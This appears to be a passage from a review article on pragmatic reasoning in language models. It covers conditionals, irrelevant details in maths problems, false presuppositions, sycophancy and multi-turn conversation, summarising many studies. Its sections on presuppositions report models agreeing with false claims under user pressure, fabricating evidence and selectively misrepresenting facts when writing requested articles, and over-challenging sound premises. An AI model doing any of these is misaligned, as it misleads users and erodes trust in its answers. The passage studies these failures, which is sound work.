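In classical logic, "if" adds neither of these. A sentence of the form "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false:

| p (lawn mowed, or hungry) | q (money paid, or pizza in oven) | Literal "if" | Lawn reading | Pizza reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True | True |
| True | False | False | False | False |
| False | True | True | False | True |
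| False | False | True | True | False |

The three readings agree whenever p is true, so only cases where p is false can distinguish them. In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) tested such cases on 25 models and 313 people in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish.

In one item, Mary had said Paul would get €50 if he mowed the lawn, but the lawn has not been mowed. The question is whether, based on what Mary says, Paul got €50, and the answer key gives "no". In another, John is not hungry, and Mary says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven". The question is whether there is pizza in the oven, and the key gives "yes". A strictly literal reader can't tell in either case, so is marked wrong on both.

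People gave the expected answer to over 88 per cent of the lawn items but only 57 per cent of the pizza items. The models varied enormously:

| Expected answers when p is false | Lawn items | Pizza items |
|---|---|---|
| People | over 88% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% | 3% |
| Falcon 7B | 6% | 47% |

Morosi and colleagues sort 20 of the 25 models into two groups. Twelve, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the truth table for literal "if". Eight, including Llama 3.3 and Kimi K2, treated every conditional as "if and only if", which gives the expected answer about the lawn but not about the pizza. Of the other five, three were inconsistent, Falcon tended to answer "yes" to everything, and a small older model got nothing right.

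From this they conclude that models are accurate in semantics, the literal meanings of words and sentences, but weak in pragmatics. The claim about semantics doesn't fit their own groups, because a model that reads every "if" as "if and only if" departs from the truth table whenever p is false and q is true. Models did as well as people on the control items, but p was true in all of those, so a model could pass with any of the three readings. At most, the results show accurate semantics in the 12 models that followed the truth table.

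The second half of the claim is better supported, since almost no model reliably gave both expected answers. But a "no" to the question "Based on what Mary says, is it true that Paul got €50?" is ambiguous. Someone might answer "no" because they think Paul wasn't paid, or because they read Mary's words literally and think they don't settle the matter. Some of the eight models that seem to read "if" as "if and only if" might therefore be reading literally, unless their written explanations rule that out.

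The scoring adds to the problem, because the researchers sorted people's answers into "true", "false" and "undetermined" but the models' answers only into "true" and "false". A clearer test would give everyone three options: Paul was paid, Paul wasn't paid, or we can't tell. It could also include a control in which Mary says that Paul will get the money only if he mows the lawn. A model that still answers "can't tell" in that control has failed at logic.

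Models built for reasoning scored about the same on average as general-purpose ones (65 and 64 per cent). This doesn't conflict with the results for "some" and "or", because Morosi and colleagues compared different models rather than varying the thinking of any one model.

### Irrelevant details in word problems

A school problem might read, "A baker makes 40 rolls on Monday and 30 on Tuesday. Five of Tuesday's rolls are smaller than usual. How many rolls does the baker have to sell?" The intended answer is 70, but a model might subtract the five smaller rolls and answer 65.

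One could defend that answer with Grice's maxims of Relation and Quantity. A reader who trusts the writer to follow them will assume that the small rolls matter. The problem asks only about the number of rolls to sell, so the small rolls presumably affect that number, most likely because the baker can't sell them. School problems encourage this reasoning because pupils usually need every number to solve them.

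The defence depends heavily on the wording. If the question were how many rolls the baker *made*, the small ones would plainly count, and a writer who wanted to exclude them would have to say so. Readers also know that exams contain traps. Some added details don't suggest any change to the calculation. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) describes an item that begins "You have a cat and a dog" and adds the probability that each has a certain weight, which nobody could reasonably take as a hint to leave out the cat.

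Freda Shi and colleagues created GSM-IC, an early test of this kind, in 2023 by adding irrelevant sentences to problems from GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths questions. The added sentences differ in how relevant they look. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) kept only the hardest ones for a later test. These were on the same topic as the question, gave a person in the problem a similar role and used numbers in the range of the correct answer. A cooperative reader would be most likely to misread these sentences as relevant, but they are also the easiest to mix up with the real information.

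Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made the problem famous with *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), which tested 25 models on GSM8K questions with changed names and numbers. They also added "NoOp" clauses, which looked relevant but did not affect the answer. Accuracy fell by up to 65 per cent, and they took this as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* points out that the models in the original study, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, are now old.

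If such errors come from a cooperative reading, a clause that seems relevant should cause more of them than a neutral clause of the same length. The wrong answers should also use the detail consistently, as 65 does in the baker problem. Telling the model that some details are irrelevant should also prevent most of the errors.

### What newer tests show

Qu and Gomes (2026) made this comparison in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. Because the original NoOp problems were never public, Qu and Gomes had Claude Opus 4.7 suggest new clauses and chose those that looked plausible but left the answer unchanged. For each one, they wrote a neutral clause with the same numbers and matched the length of the two problems, so the problems differ mainly in whether the added clause seems relevant to the calculation.

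The researchers found 346 pairs in which Llama 3.3 70B solved the neutral version and failed the other. Length and extra numbers can't explain those failures. Since they chose clauses that looked relevant, the researchers probably also chose ones that invite a cooperative reading.

They then looked for where in the model the error arose. The model processes text through 80 successive layers. One layer at a time, they replaced the internal representation of a failed problem with that of its neutral partner. Up to layer 22, the swap fully restored the model's confidence in the right answer, but by layer 36 it had almost no effect. In other experiments, they had found that the model chooses which operations to perform in the layers between these two. It seems to fill in the numbers and do the arithmetic later.

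To check this, they strengthened 134 components in those layers that seemed to suppress use of the irrelevant clause. The model then solved 51 per cent of the problems it had failed. Strengthening a similar number of random components elsewhere fixed 19 per cent. The targeted components therefore matter, but part of the gain came simply from disturbing the model.

Choosing the wrong operations fits the cooperative explanation, because a reader who thinks the small rolls don't count will subtract them. But a model would make the same error if it had merely learned that a phrase such as "five of them" often comes before a subtraction. Locating an error inside a model therefore doesn't show whether the model had a good reason for it. *Lost in the Noise* reports that Qwen3-4B-Thinking gave much more weight to the irrelevant text when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This leaves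 the same question open, because a model that interpreted the text as relevant would also give it more weight.

The problem also affects newer models and subjects beyond school maths. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems, each with and without an irrelevant passage that looked relevant. Adding the passage reduced accuracy by 12.3 points on average and lowered the score of every model except Claude Sonnet 4, whose score barely changed. Models that think by default lost about 11 points and models with no thinking mode lost about 14, a difference that could be due to chance.

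Most of the wrong answers still followed from the reasoning the models gave. The share of answers that followed from the stated reasoning was 86 per cent without the passage and 85 per cent with it, while the share with correct reasoning fell from 58 to 46 per cent. We would expect this if the models had worked from a different reading of the question, but also if they had picked the wrong method at the start.

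Akimitsu also asked each question five times. With the passage, models without a thinking mode answered slightly more consistently but got more answers wrong. Models that think by default became slightly less consistent. A stable misreading should produce the same wrong answer each time, so it fits the first group's results better than the second's. But the differences were only one or two percentage points. The study also did not compare the passage with a neutral one of the same length, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from the extra text, which added about 37 words to a typical 226-word problem.

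Cooperative reading explains less well why models do worse as irrelevant details pile up. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) added one to 15 irrelevant details to maths problems. On problems that needed five steps, the share of Grok-3-Beta's solutions with correct steps fell from 43 per cent with one irrelevant detail to 19 per cent with 15. A careful reader who saw 15 details with no clear use would start to doubt that the writer meant them all to matter. The drop was also steeper on problems with more steps, which suggests that the models had trouble keeping track of the solution.

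Even so, models sometimes build the added detail into their solutions. *BanglaMATH* (2025), which tests models on school problems in Bangla, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 changed their reasoning to fit irrelevant details and often reached the wrong answer as a result.

### Does a warning remove the errors?

Warning a model that some details are irrelevant is the most direct way to cancel the assumption that every detail matters. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini scored higher on school maths problems with irrelevant content when the prompt told them to ignore it. This shows that a warning can help at least two older models, but not that it removes the errors. Akimitsu's results don't show whether a warning would help newer models, because the prompt asked for a full explanation without saying that some of the information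 was useless. That request raised accuracy by about six points with or without the irrelevant passage, so it didn't reduce the harm the passage caused.

Even a large improvement would be hard to interpret, because a warning tells a cooperative reader that the usual assumption doesn't hold but also prompts a careless reader to check each detail. A more precise control would be to add an explicit sentence to the baker problem, such as "The smaller rolls are for sale too." If the model then answers 70, it had probably taken the small rolls to be unfit for sale. If it still answers 65, the pragmatic explanation fails for that item.

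A test of warning models about irrelevant details should also include problems in which every detail matters, because a warned model may ignore information it needs. Suppose a warning raises accuracy from 75 to 90 per cent on problems with an irrelevant detail but lowers it from 95 to 88 per cent on problems without one. If one problem in ten has an irrelevant detail, overall accuracy falls from 93 to 88.2 per cent. A researcher who tested only the problems with irrelevant details would report a gain of 15 points.

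## When a model accepts a false assumption, does it lack the fact?

A question can mislead a model by taking something false for granted. "When did Sydney become the capital of Australia?" presupposes that Sydney is the capital. A model that answers "1901" may lack the fact that the capital is Canberra. It may have the fact but miss what the question presupposes. Or it may detect the false presupposition and answer as if it were true, as people often do to keep a conversation moving.

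Most benchmarks would record the same error in all three cases. Two follow-up questions, each asked in a separate run, help to tell them apart:

| Explanation | "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" | "What does the original question take for granted, and is it true?" |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks the fact | Wrong or unsure | Finds the assumption but can't correct it |
| Misses the presupposition | Right | Fails to find it, or finds it only because the prompt says to look |
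| Notices and goes along | Right | Finds and corrects it |

The second follow-up has a weakness, because telling the model to look for an assumption can reveal one it had missed. Direct questions can rule out ignorance fairly well, but the other two explanations are much harder to separate.

### CREPE and questions from real users

Early work mostly tested whether models could spot false presuppositions at all. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) contains about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter contained a false presupposition, as in "How exactly is current stored in power plants?" Annotators identified these with the help of the most upvoted reply, which often corrected the mistake.

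People found the task hard without that reply. On a scale of 0 to 100 that penalises both missed falsehoods and false alarms, they scored 85 with the reply and 71 without it. Of 44 human errors that the researchers examined, about a third came from ambiguity, either in the language or in whether the writer had made the assumption at all. Another 9 per cent came from disagreement about whether the falsehood was worth correcting. For example, one user asked how insects survive the winter "when they have such a short lifespan". Some insects live for years, but a helpful reply could reasonably leave that uncorrected.

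CREPE doesn't include a direct question about each disputed fact, so a wrong answer could still come from ignorance.

### Direct and loaded questions about German parties

Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, supplied the missing direct questions. They took 38 political claims from the Wahl-O-Mat, an official German voting-advice tool, which records whether each party agrees with them. For four parties, this gave 147 positions that the researchers could use. They wrote three kinds of question in German about each position. For example, the far-right AfD favours permanent border controls between EU countries:

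- A direct question with the answer "yes": is it true that the AfD is in favour of the controls?
- A direct question with the answer "no": is it true that the AfD is not in favour of them?
- A loaded question: did voters resent the fact that the AfD is not in favour of them?

The 882 loaded questions, six for each position, used verbs such as "resent" and "discover". The researchers asked GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, all now old, every question three times. Seven annotators sorted the answers to the loaded questions by whether they rejected the false presupposition, accepted it or left the matter unclear. Answers stating that the model lacked the knowledge to answer counted as rejections.

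| | Direct, answer "yes" | Direct, answer "no" | Loaded: rejected | Loaded: accepted | Loaded: unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 41.4% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.7% | 50.2% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 43.1% | 10.4% | 64.1% | 25.5% |

All three models answered direct questions correctly far more often than they rejected false presuppositions in loaded ones. To find out how much ignorance contributed to the failures, the researchers grouped the loaded questions by how many of the six direct questions about the same position the model got right. Using both kinds of direct question was sensible because a model that says "yes" to everything gets exactly three right and falls in the second-lowest group.

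Lachenmaier and colleagues report scores for the groups instead of rejection rates. A rejection earns 2 points, an unclear answer 1 and an acceptance 0, so the total for three answers to a loaded question ranges from 0, when the model accepted the falsehood every time, to 6.

| Direct answers correct | GPT-4o: accepted every time | Mistral: accepted every time | Llama: scored 4 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
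| 0–1 of 6 | 85% | 27% | 20% |
| 2–3 of 6 | 41% | 36% | 25% |
| 4–5 of 6 | 31% | 30% | 34% |
| 6 of 6 | – | 33% | 52% |

GPT-4o was much more likely to reject a falsehood when it had the relevant fact. When it had answered all six direct questions correctly, it rejected the falsehood all three times for 53 per cent of loaded questions. For the other 47 per cent, it failed to reject the falsehood at least one of the three times, although it apparently had the fact. Mistral accepted falsehoods about as often when it had the fact as when it didn't, so lacking the fact explains little of its behaviour.

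Llama rejected more false assumptions when it answered more of the direct questions correctly, but its direct answers were barely more accurate than guessing. Independent guesses would give four or five correct answers out of six about a third of the time, so some of Llama's apparent knowledge was probably luck.

Accuracy on the direct questions depends on more than knowledge too. GPT-4o was 26 points more accurate when the correct answer was "yes", and Mistral was 37 points more accurate. The researchers compare this to face-saving, in which people avoid contradicting someone openly to spare them embarrassment. A model that knows a fact but tends to agree will get some direct questions wrong and be placed in a low-knowledge group. Its acceptance of the loaded question then looks like ignorance, so the grouping may overstate how much missing knowledge matters.

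Rejecting a false assumption doesn't prove that a model has the fact, either. GPT-4o rejected a quarter of the loaded questions about the AfD every time, even with only two or three direct answers right. It may have learned to reject claims about a controversial party more readily.

### Triggers, embedding and plausibility

If models miss presuppositions because of how a sentence is built, the grammar of the question should matter. Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, tested this on the same three models. Their 1,104 German questions presupposed that a leading politician had done something at another party's conference. The researchers varied four things:

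- the trigger, with 23 words and constructions of seven types, including verbs such as "stop" and clauses with "after"
- the embedding, meaning whether the trigger appeared in a plain question, a negated one or one with a word such as "possibly"
- the activity, which was either likely, such as giving a speech, or unlikely, such as karaoke
- the political distance between the two parties

GPT-4o rejected 84 per cent of the false presuppositions, Llama 16 per cent and Mistral 2 per cent. (The paper's text puts Llama at 50 per cent, but according to its results table that is roughly how often Llama accepted them.)

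| Presuppositions rejected | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 84.5% | 20.5% |
| Negated question | 84.9% | 16.3% |
| Question with "possibly" | 82.8% | 9.4% |
| Likely activity | 73.7% | 11.4% |
| Unlikely activity | 94.3% | 19.7% |

Llama rejected less than half as many false presuppositions when they were embedded in a question with a word such as "possibly", but embedding made almost no difference to GPT-4o. The type of trigger had less consistent effects. GPT-4o did worst with possessives, rejecting 74 per cent, while Llama did best with them.

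Plausibility had a much larger effect on GPT-4o. Human accommodation also depends on plausibility, but ignorance could produce the same pattern. A model can guess that a party leader didn't sing karaoke at a rival's conference, but it may not know who gave speeches there. The study didn't include direct questions about the facts, which could have helped separate the two explanations.

Some of the answers counted as accepting a presupposition are also debatable. One question was whether the audience possibly applauded when Janine Wissler, then a leader of the Left party, stopped her magic show at the AfD conference. Llama answered "No", adding that there was no evidence of applause, and the annotators counted this as acceptance. "No" is literally defensible, because nobody applauds the end of a show that never took place, but it is a poor answer because it leaves the user believing the show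 happened. Asking Llama whether the show took place would reveal whether it also treated the show as real.

### From a neutral question to a strong one

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, varied how strongly a question endorsed a claim and whether the model used thinking. They collected about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge and wrote each into five queries. For the false claim that the Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile, the levels were:

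1. **Neutral:** the user asks the model to verify the claim.
2. **Mild:** the user has heard the claim and wants to know more.
3. **Unequivocal:** the user calls it "widely accepted" and asks for further evidence.
4. **Writing request:** the user has found "credible sources" and wants help with an article confirming it.
5. **Writing demand:** the user tells the model to compile a report confirming it.

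The researchers tested six models in December 2025 and January 2026. Another model labelled each answer as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing with it or neutral, and its labels closely matched those of human annotators on a sample of 397 answers. Thinking raised overall accuracy by about 2 to 11 percentage points, but models with thinking still failed to challenge 26 to 42 per cent of the false claims, averaged over the five levels.

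That average says little about presupposition by itself, because models made many of the same errors on neutral queries:

| False claims rejected | Neutral, thinking | Unequivocal, thinking | Demand, thinking | Neutral, little or no thinking | Demand, little or no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.8% | 63.4% | 29.6% | 72.7% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.0% | 69.5% | 55.2% | 74.7% | 36.5% |
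| Qwen3-32B | 78.9% | 67.9% | 52.9% | 73.2% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79.2% | 66.7% | 63.3% | 79.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.7% | 74.5% | 60.7% | 79.7% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% | 76.4% | 58.8% | 82.9% | 45.3% |

With thinking on, the models failed to reject 15 to 21 per cent of false claims even when the user simply asked them to verify the claim. In those cases, the model may have lacked the fact, the claim's label may have been wrong, or the judge may have misread the answer. For each model, this error rate is between half and two-thirds of its average across all five levels.

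The change from neutral to strong wording is more informative because the claim stays the same. If Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly rejects a claim on a neutral query but supports it on a stronger one, it didn't lack the fact. Missing knowledge therefore can't explain why its rejection rate fell by 25 points between the neutral query and the writing demand. Its accuracy on true claims rose from 80 to 91 per cent with the same change in wording, so strong wording made the model more likely to agree whether or not the claim was true.

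In the same comparison, more thinking made no difference for GPT-5 Mini on neutral queries but added 9 points on writing demands. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it added 1 point on neutral queries and 13.5 on writing demands. Thinking seems to have helped these two models more in resisting a user's wording than in recalling facts. But it lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's rejection rate on writing demands from 74 to 68 per cent.

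### When the user asks for a supporting article

The two strongest levels change the task as well as the wording. People ask for one-sided texts for debates, satire and exercises in persuasion, and a competent writer can argue for a claim without believing it. A model that writes the Sphinx report might correctly place the statue west of the Nile if asked where it is. The judge considers only the opinion in the text, so it would still count the report as agreement with a false claim.

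The request for an article may account for much of the apparent effect of presupposition strength. Models with thinking lost 8 to 15 points between the neutral and the unequivocal query, where every version asks for information. Five of the six lost a further 14 to 34 points when the query became a demand to write an article. Only GPT-5 Mini lost less on this second step, about 3 points.

Not all of these answers should be excused as obedient writing. A "comprehensive report" is normally factual, and nothing in the demand suggests a debate or a joke. In the writing request, the user mentions credible sources and so probably believes the claim. A model could write the text and add a sentence saying that the claim is false. An experimenter could test the excuse by stating the purpose in the prompt, with one version saying, "This is for a debating class, and I know the claim is false," and another,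 "I'm publishing this as fact." The model is responding to the user's intent if it writes freely in the first case but corrects the user in the second, and not if it writes the same article in both.

Sathyanathan and colleagues also read the thinking behind 240 answers in which gpt-oss-20b or Qwen3-32B supported a false claim. In 57 per cent of them, the model expressed uncertainty, which suggests that it hadn't simply overlooked the claim. In 43 per cent, it used evidence selectively or misrepresented facts, and in about 12 per cent it made evidence up, almost always when the user wanted an article. The researchers call some of this deceptive and suggest that models may assume the user wants agreement. But a one-sided article requires selecting evidence, though not inventing it. The study sampled only failures, so we can't tell whether the models were any less uncertain when they corrected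 the user.

### Does the model register the falsehood?

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) describes a test of Minerva-7B, a small model, on 25 facts. The test paired each fact with one falsehood and framed that falsehood in five ways. The model gave the wrong answer to 18 of the 25 questions that presupposed the falsehood, but to only 3 of the 25 that stated it as a premise. Since the facts were the same, ignorance can't explain the difference. Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it has the fact while it gives the false answer.

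Across all five framings the model made 29 errors. In 25 of them, the true answer was detectable in the model's internal processing, by the loose standard of ranking among the ten leading candidates. It ranked first in only five. The model had some access to the truth, but that does not mean it noticed the contradiction.

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, ran a larger test with 1,000 CREPE questions, half of them with false presuppositions, and five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. Wagner measured how well different signals separated the two halves, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

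| Signal | Score |
|---|---|
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.49–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| Words of the question alone | 0.59 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.69–0.73 |
| Simpler measure of the same internal states | 0.74–0.78 |

The models answered questions with false premises about as confidently as sound ones. Their internal states contained more information than their answers showed, even when Wagner asked them outright. It is hard to say simply that the models missed or noticed the false premises, because a researcher's classifier can detect a pattern that the model itself never uses.

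### Politeness, sycophancy or a reasonable reading

Sycophancy, which in AI research usually means agreeing with users even when this makes an answer less accurate, is the main alternative to the pragmatic explanation. Definitions differ on whether the model must know that the claim it accepts is false. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) limits the strict sense to claims that the model knows to be false, and its dataset leaves out facts that a small test model gets wrong. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) also includes cases in which a model sacrifices accuracy by proceeding as if a user's premise were true. The Sydney answer could count as sycophancy under the second definition even if the model had missed the presupposition.

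Politeness can change how a model words a correction without preventing it. A scoring guide in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) treats "I understand why you might think that" as not sycophantic if the model goes on to correct the user, but treats "You are right" followed by a correction as often sycophantic. A polite correction can also be an implicature, as when a model replies that Australia's parliament has met in Canberra since 1927 and leaves the user to infer the correction. Lachenmaier and colleagues accepted such indirect corrections, but a stricter scorer might not.

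Scorers can also be strict about what counts as accepting a false premise. *SPINE* (2026) reuses 100 CREPE questions to test whether models give in under pressure. It counts a model as giving in only if the model asserts the false premise unconditionally in its own voice, so an answer of just "1901" probably wouldn't count.

One way to test for sycophancy is to keep the false claim the same and change who makes it. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) added a wrong answer to trivia questions and attributed it either to a "verified source" or to a user claiming to be an expert. In seven of eight models, attributing it to the verified source overturned 45 to 88 per cent of the answers that had been correct. This attribution had a larger effect than the user's claim in most models, although OLMo-2 responded similarly to both and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted both.

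Deference to a source and deference to a user also seem to work differently inside the model. In Qwen3.5, suppressing the internal pattern associated with a source lowered agreement with a wrong source by 70 points and agreement with a wrong user by 17. Suppressing the pattern associated with a user lowered agreement with a wrong source by 11 points and agreement with a wrong user by 42.

These were stated claims, not presuppositions, but the result affects how we should read the Sphinx queries. "Widely accepted" and "credible sources" appeal to outside authority as well as to the user's belief, so some agreement that looks like flattery may be trust in evidence the user says exists. Trusting a source is often reasonable, though less so when the model already has the correct answer.

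In tests of GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models, *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) also varies whether the user can see the answer. A model that goes along with a claim only to win the user's approval should respond differently when the user can't see its answer, while a model that has accepted the claim as evidence should respond the same way in both cases.

It also helps to record how sure the model was before the user spoke. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) lets models answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain", then tracks what happens when the user states a wrong belief. The study treats a switch to the wrong answer as consistent with sycophancy, whether the model was first correct or uncertain. A switch from a correct answer is much stronger evidence, because someone who doesn't know a fact can reasonably accept another person's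 word for it.

Either sycophancy or a missed presupposition could explain GPT-4o's errors on party positions that it knew. Its preference for "yes" on direct questions supports sycophancy, since those questions state the claim openly. But GPT-4o judged replies to such questions better than it produced them, so it may sometimes have failed to check a premise that it could have recognised as false. A reasonable reading of the request is a less likely explanation here than for the Sphinx report, because a user who asks whether voters "discovered" a party's position gains nothing from an answer that confirms the wrong position.

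### The cost of checking every presupposition

Telling a model to look for false assumptions also makes it reject true ones. When Wagner told a model to check premises, it challenged both sound and false ones, with 57 per cent false challenges. A test containing only questions with false assumptions would miss this, because a model that objected to everything would get full marks. Lachenmaier and colleagues collected answers to questions with true presuppositions but didn't analyse them, so their rejection rates can't rule out indiscriminate objections.

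*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on users' own devices, with sound questions as controls. The model answered 69 per cent of 110 questions with false premises as if nothing were wrong, and wrongly declined only 0.7 per cent of 150 sound questions. The paper concludes that the model fails to recognise false premises. The controls rule out general caution, but a model that recognised the premises as false and answered anyway would produce the same figures.

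Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, measured the drawbacks of checking for false presuppositions across four benchmarks, including CREPE. They compared plain questioning with several methods that make a model look for false presuppositions, using Gemini 3 Flash and four smaller open models. A judging model scored each answer from 1 to 5, where 5 meant fully correcting a false presupposition or, if the question was sound, answering normally without needless doubts.

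Methods that did better on false presuppositions almost always did worse on sound questions. Gemini's results on questions about cancer, without outside documents, show how steep the trade-off can be:

| Method | False presupposition fully corrected | Sound question answered normally | Weighted score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 29% | 100% | 4.63 |
| Look for false assumptions first | 92% | 5% | 1.66 |
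| Prompt tuned on false presuppositions only | 97% | 21% | 2.86 |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 50% | 96% | 4.65 |

The weighted scores follow the researchers' formula:

weighted score = 0.13 × average score on false presuppositions + 0.87 × average score on sound questions

The weight of 0.13 comes from 100 questions that people had asked chatbots, about 13 of which contained a false presupposition. Wang and colleagues conclude that plain questioning works best overall. In this example, the prompt tuned on both kinds of question does just as well and corrects many more falsehoods, so the trade-off isn't always severe.

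Gemini's main weakness was fact-checking. The researchers gave it the presuppositions, so it no longer had to find them, and asked whether each was true. On the cancer questions, it correctly judged 93 of 100 false presuppositions but only 38 of 116 true ones. With thinking turned on, it got 98 of the false ones and 25 of the true ones right. With web search and no thinking, it recognised only 36 of the true ones. It did much better on simpler facts about people and places, recognising 74 per cent of true presuppositions without help and 76 per cent with web search.

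Gemini's 93 per cent score on false presuppositions is therefore weak evidence of what it knew, because it also called two-thirds of the true ones false. The same doubt applies to any model with a high score on false presuppositions alone.

The best method depends on how common false assumptions are. Based on Gemini's scores in the table, checking for false assumptions first would beat plain questioning only if more than about 60 per cent of questions contained one. That is true of some benchmarks but probably not of ordinary use. The calculation treats both kinds of error as equally bad, but a patient who goes on believing a myth about cancer treatment may be harmed more than one who reads an unnecessary correction. A medical service could reasonably give more weight to missing a false assumption.

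## When a conversation unfolds over many turns, do models forget or misjudge what the user wants?

A user can leave a detail out of the first message and add it in the third. People usually cope with this, but a model that can solve a problem when given all the details at once often fails when they arrive one by one. It may forget an early detail or misjudge what the user wants. Its own earlier answers may also mislead it.

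### One instruction in several messages

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) measured the loss by splitting instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. In one maths problem, Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to reach 60. The split version opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and gives the numbers in later messages.

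Another model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It has all the pieces and reveals at most one per message, choosing one that fits the conversation and rewording it. The tested model is not told that the request is incomplete, and may ask questions or attempt an answer. The conversation ends when an attempt is correct or the pieces run out.

The experiment covered 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and six tasks: writing code, querying databases, calling software tools, solving school maths problems, describing tables and summarising documents. With 600 instructions and ten runs of each, it produced more than 200,000 conversations. Every model did worse on every task when the instruction was split, and the average loss was 39 per cent of the one-message score. (The paper's introduction gives a smaller loss, from 90 to 65 per cent, but the results table supports the 39.)

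As a control, Laban and Hayashi put the same pieces into a single message as a bulleted list. Models kept 95.1 per cent of their original score, so the splitting had removed little information and the choppy wording did little harm. Many turns alone aren't enough to cause the loss either. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o translated a document just as well when it arrived two sentences at a time, because they could finish each part without revising the rest.

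The control cannot detect errors in the simulated user's rewording, because the list contains the pieces as originally written. Laban and Hayashi checked several hundred conversations and found that simulation errors had disadvantaged the model in fewer than 2 per cent. Such errors may be more common among the hardest tasks. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) describes a check of 73 maths, code and database tasks that a model had usually failed in split form. For nine of them, including six of the 25 code tasks, GPT-5 judged that the user's messages no longer gave enough information to solve the problem. Failure on such a task does not show that the model forgot or misread anything.

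### Lost aptitude and lost reliability

Laban and Hayashi divided the loss into two parts, using the ten runs of each instruction:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude measures a model's performance in its best runs, and unreliability measures the gap between its best and worst runs. Splitting the instruction lowered aptitude by 16 per cent on average but more than doubled unreliability, to about 50 points. The researchers conclude that models mostly lose reliability rather than aptitude, and that they don't recover once they go wrong.

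These measures make that result likely whatever the cause. Four of the six tasks allow only right or wrong answers, so each run scores 0 or 100. Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten one-message runs but in only six of ten conversations. Its aptitude stays at 100 because its best runs still succeed, while its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. Aptitude starts to fall only when fewer than about two runs in ten succeed. Separating aptitude from unreliability shows that models can still solve most of these problems some of the time, but not why the other runs fail.

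Laban and Hayashi found that models often answered before they had the necessary details, filled the gaps with assumptions and then built on those answers. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between, which is closer to forgetting than to misjudging. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

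### The case for misjudged intent

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a pragmatic explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. People leave things out and expect the listener to fill them in. A model trained to be helpful fills them in with what a typical user would mean, and goes wrong when the actual user means something else. On their account, an early guess is a sensible response to an incomplete request.

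They express this in a formula, where C is the conversation, I a possible intent and R the response:

P(R | C) = sum over all I of P(I | C) × P(R | I)

The first factor is the chance that the model infers that intent from the conversation, and the second is the chance that it gives that response once it knows the intent. Suppose a model infers the right intent 60 per cent of the time, solves the task in 90 per cent of those cases and never succeeds otherwise. Its score is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54 per cent. Raising the second factor to 95 per cent would add only three points, so a model that got better at solving problems would gain little unless it also understood the user better.

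Their remedy is to have one model, the Mediator, read the transcript and write out a complete request in the user's voice. The model that does the task then receives this request instead of the conversation. The system learns how to rewrite by comparing five failed conversations per task with the original full instructions and drawing up general rules, without changing any model's weights.

Liu and colleagues compared this with a summary of the conversation and with Mem0, a memory system that stores facts about the user and retrieves them later. For GPT-4o-mini, the averages over code, database, tool and maths tasks were:

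| GPT-4o-mini | Accuracy | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Full instruction | 86.9% | – |
| Split | 53.6% | – |
| Split, with a summary | 54.7% | 3% |
| Split, with Mem0 | 56.5% | 9% |
| Split, with rewriting | 73.9% | 61% |

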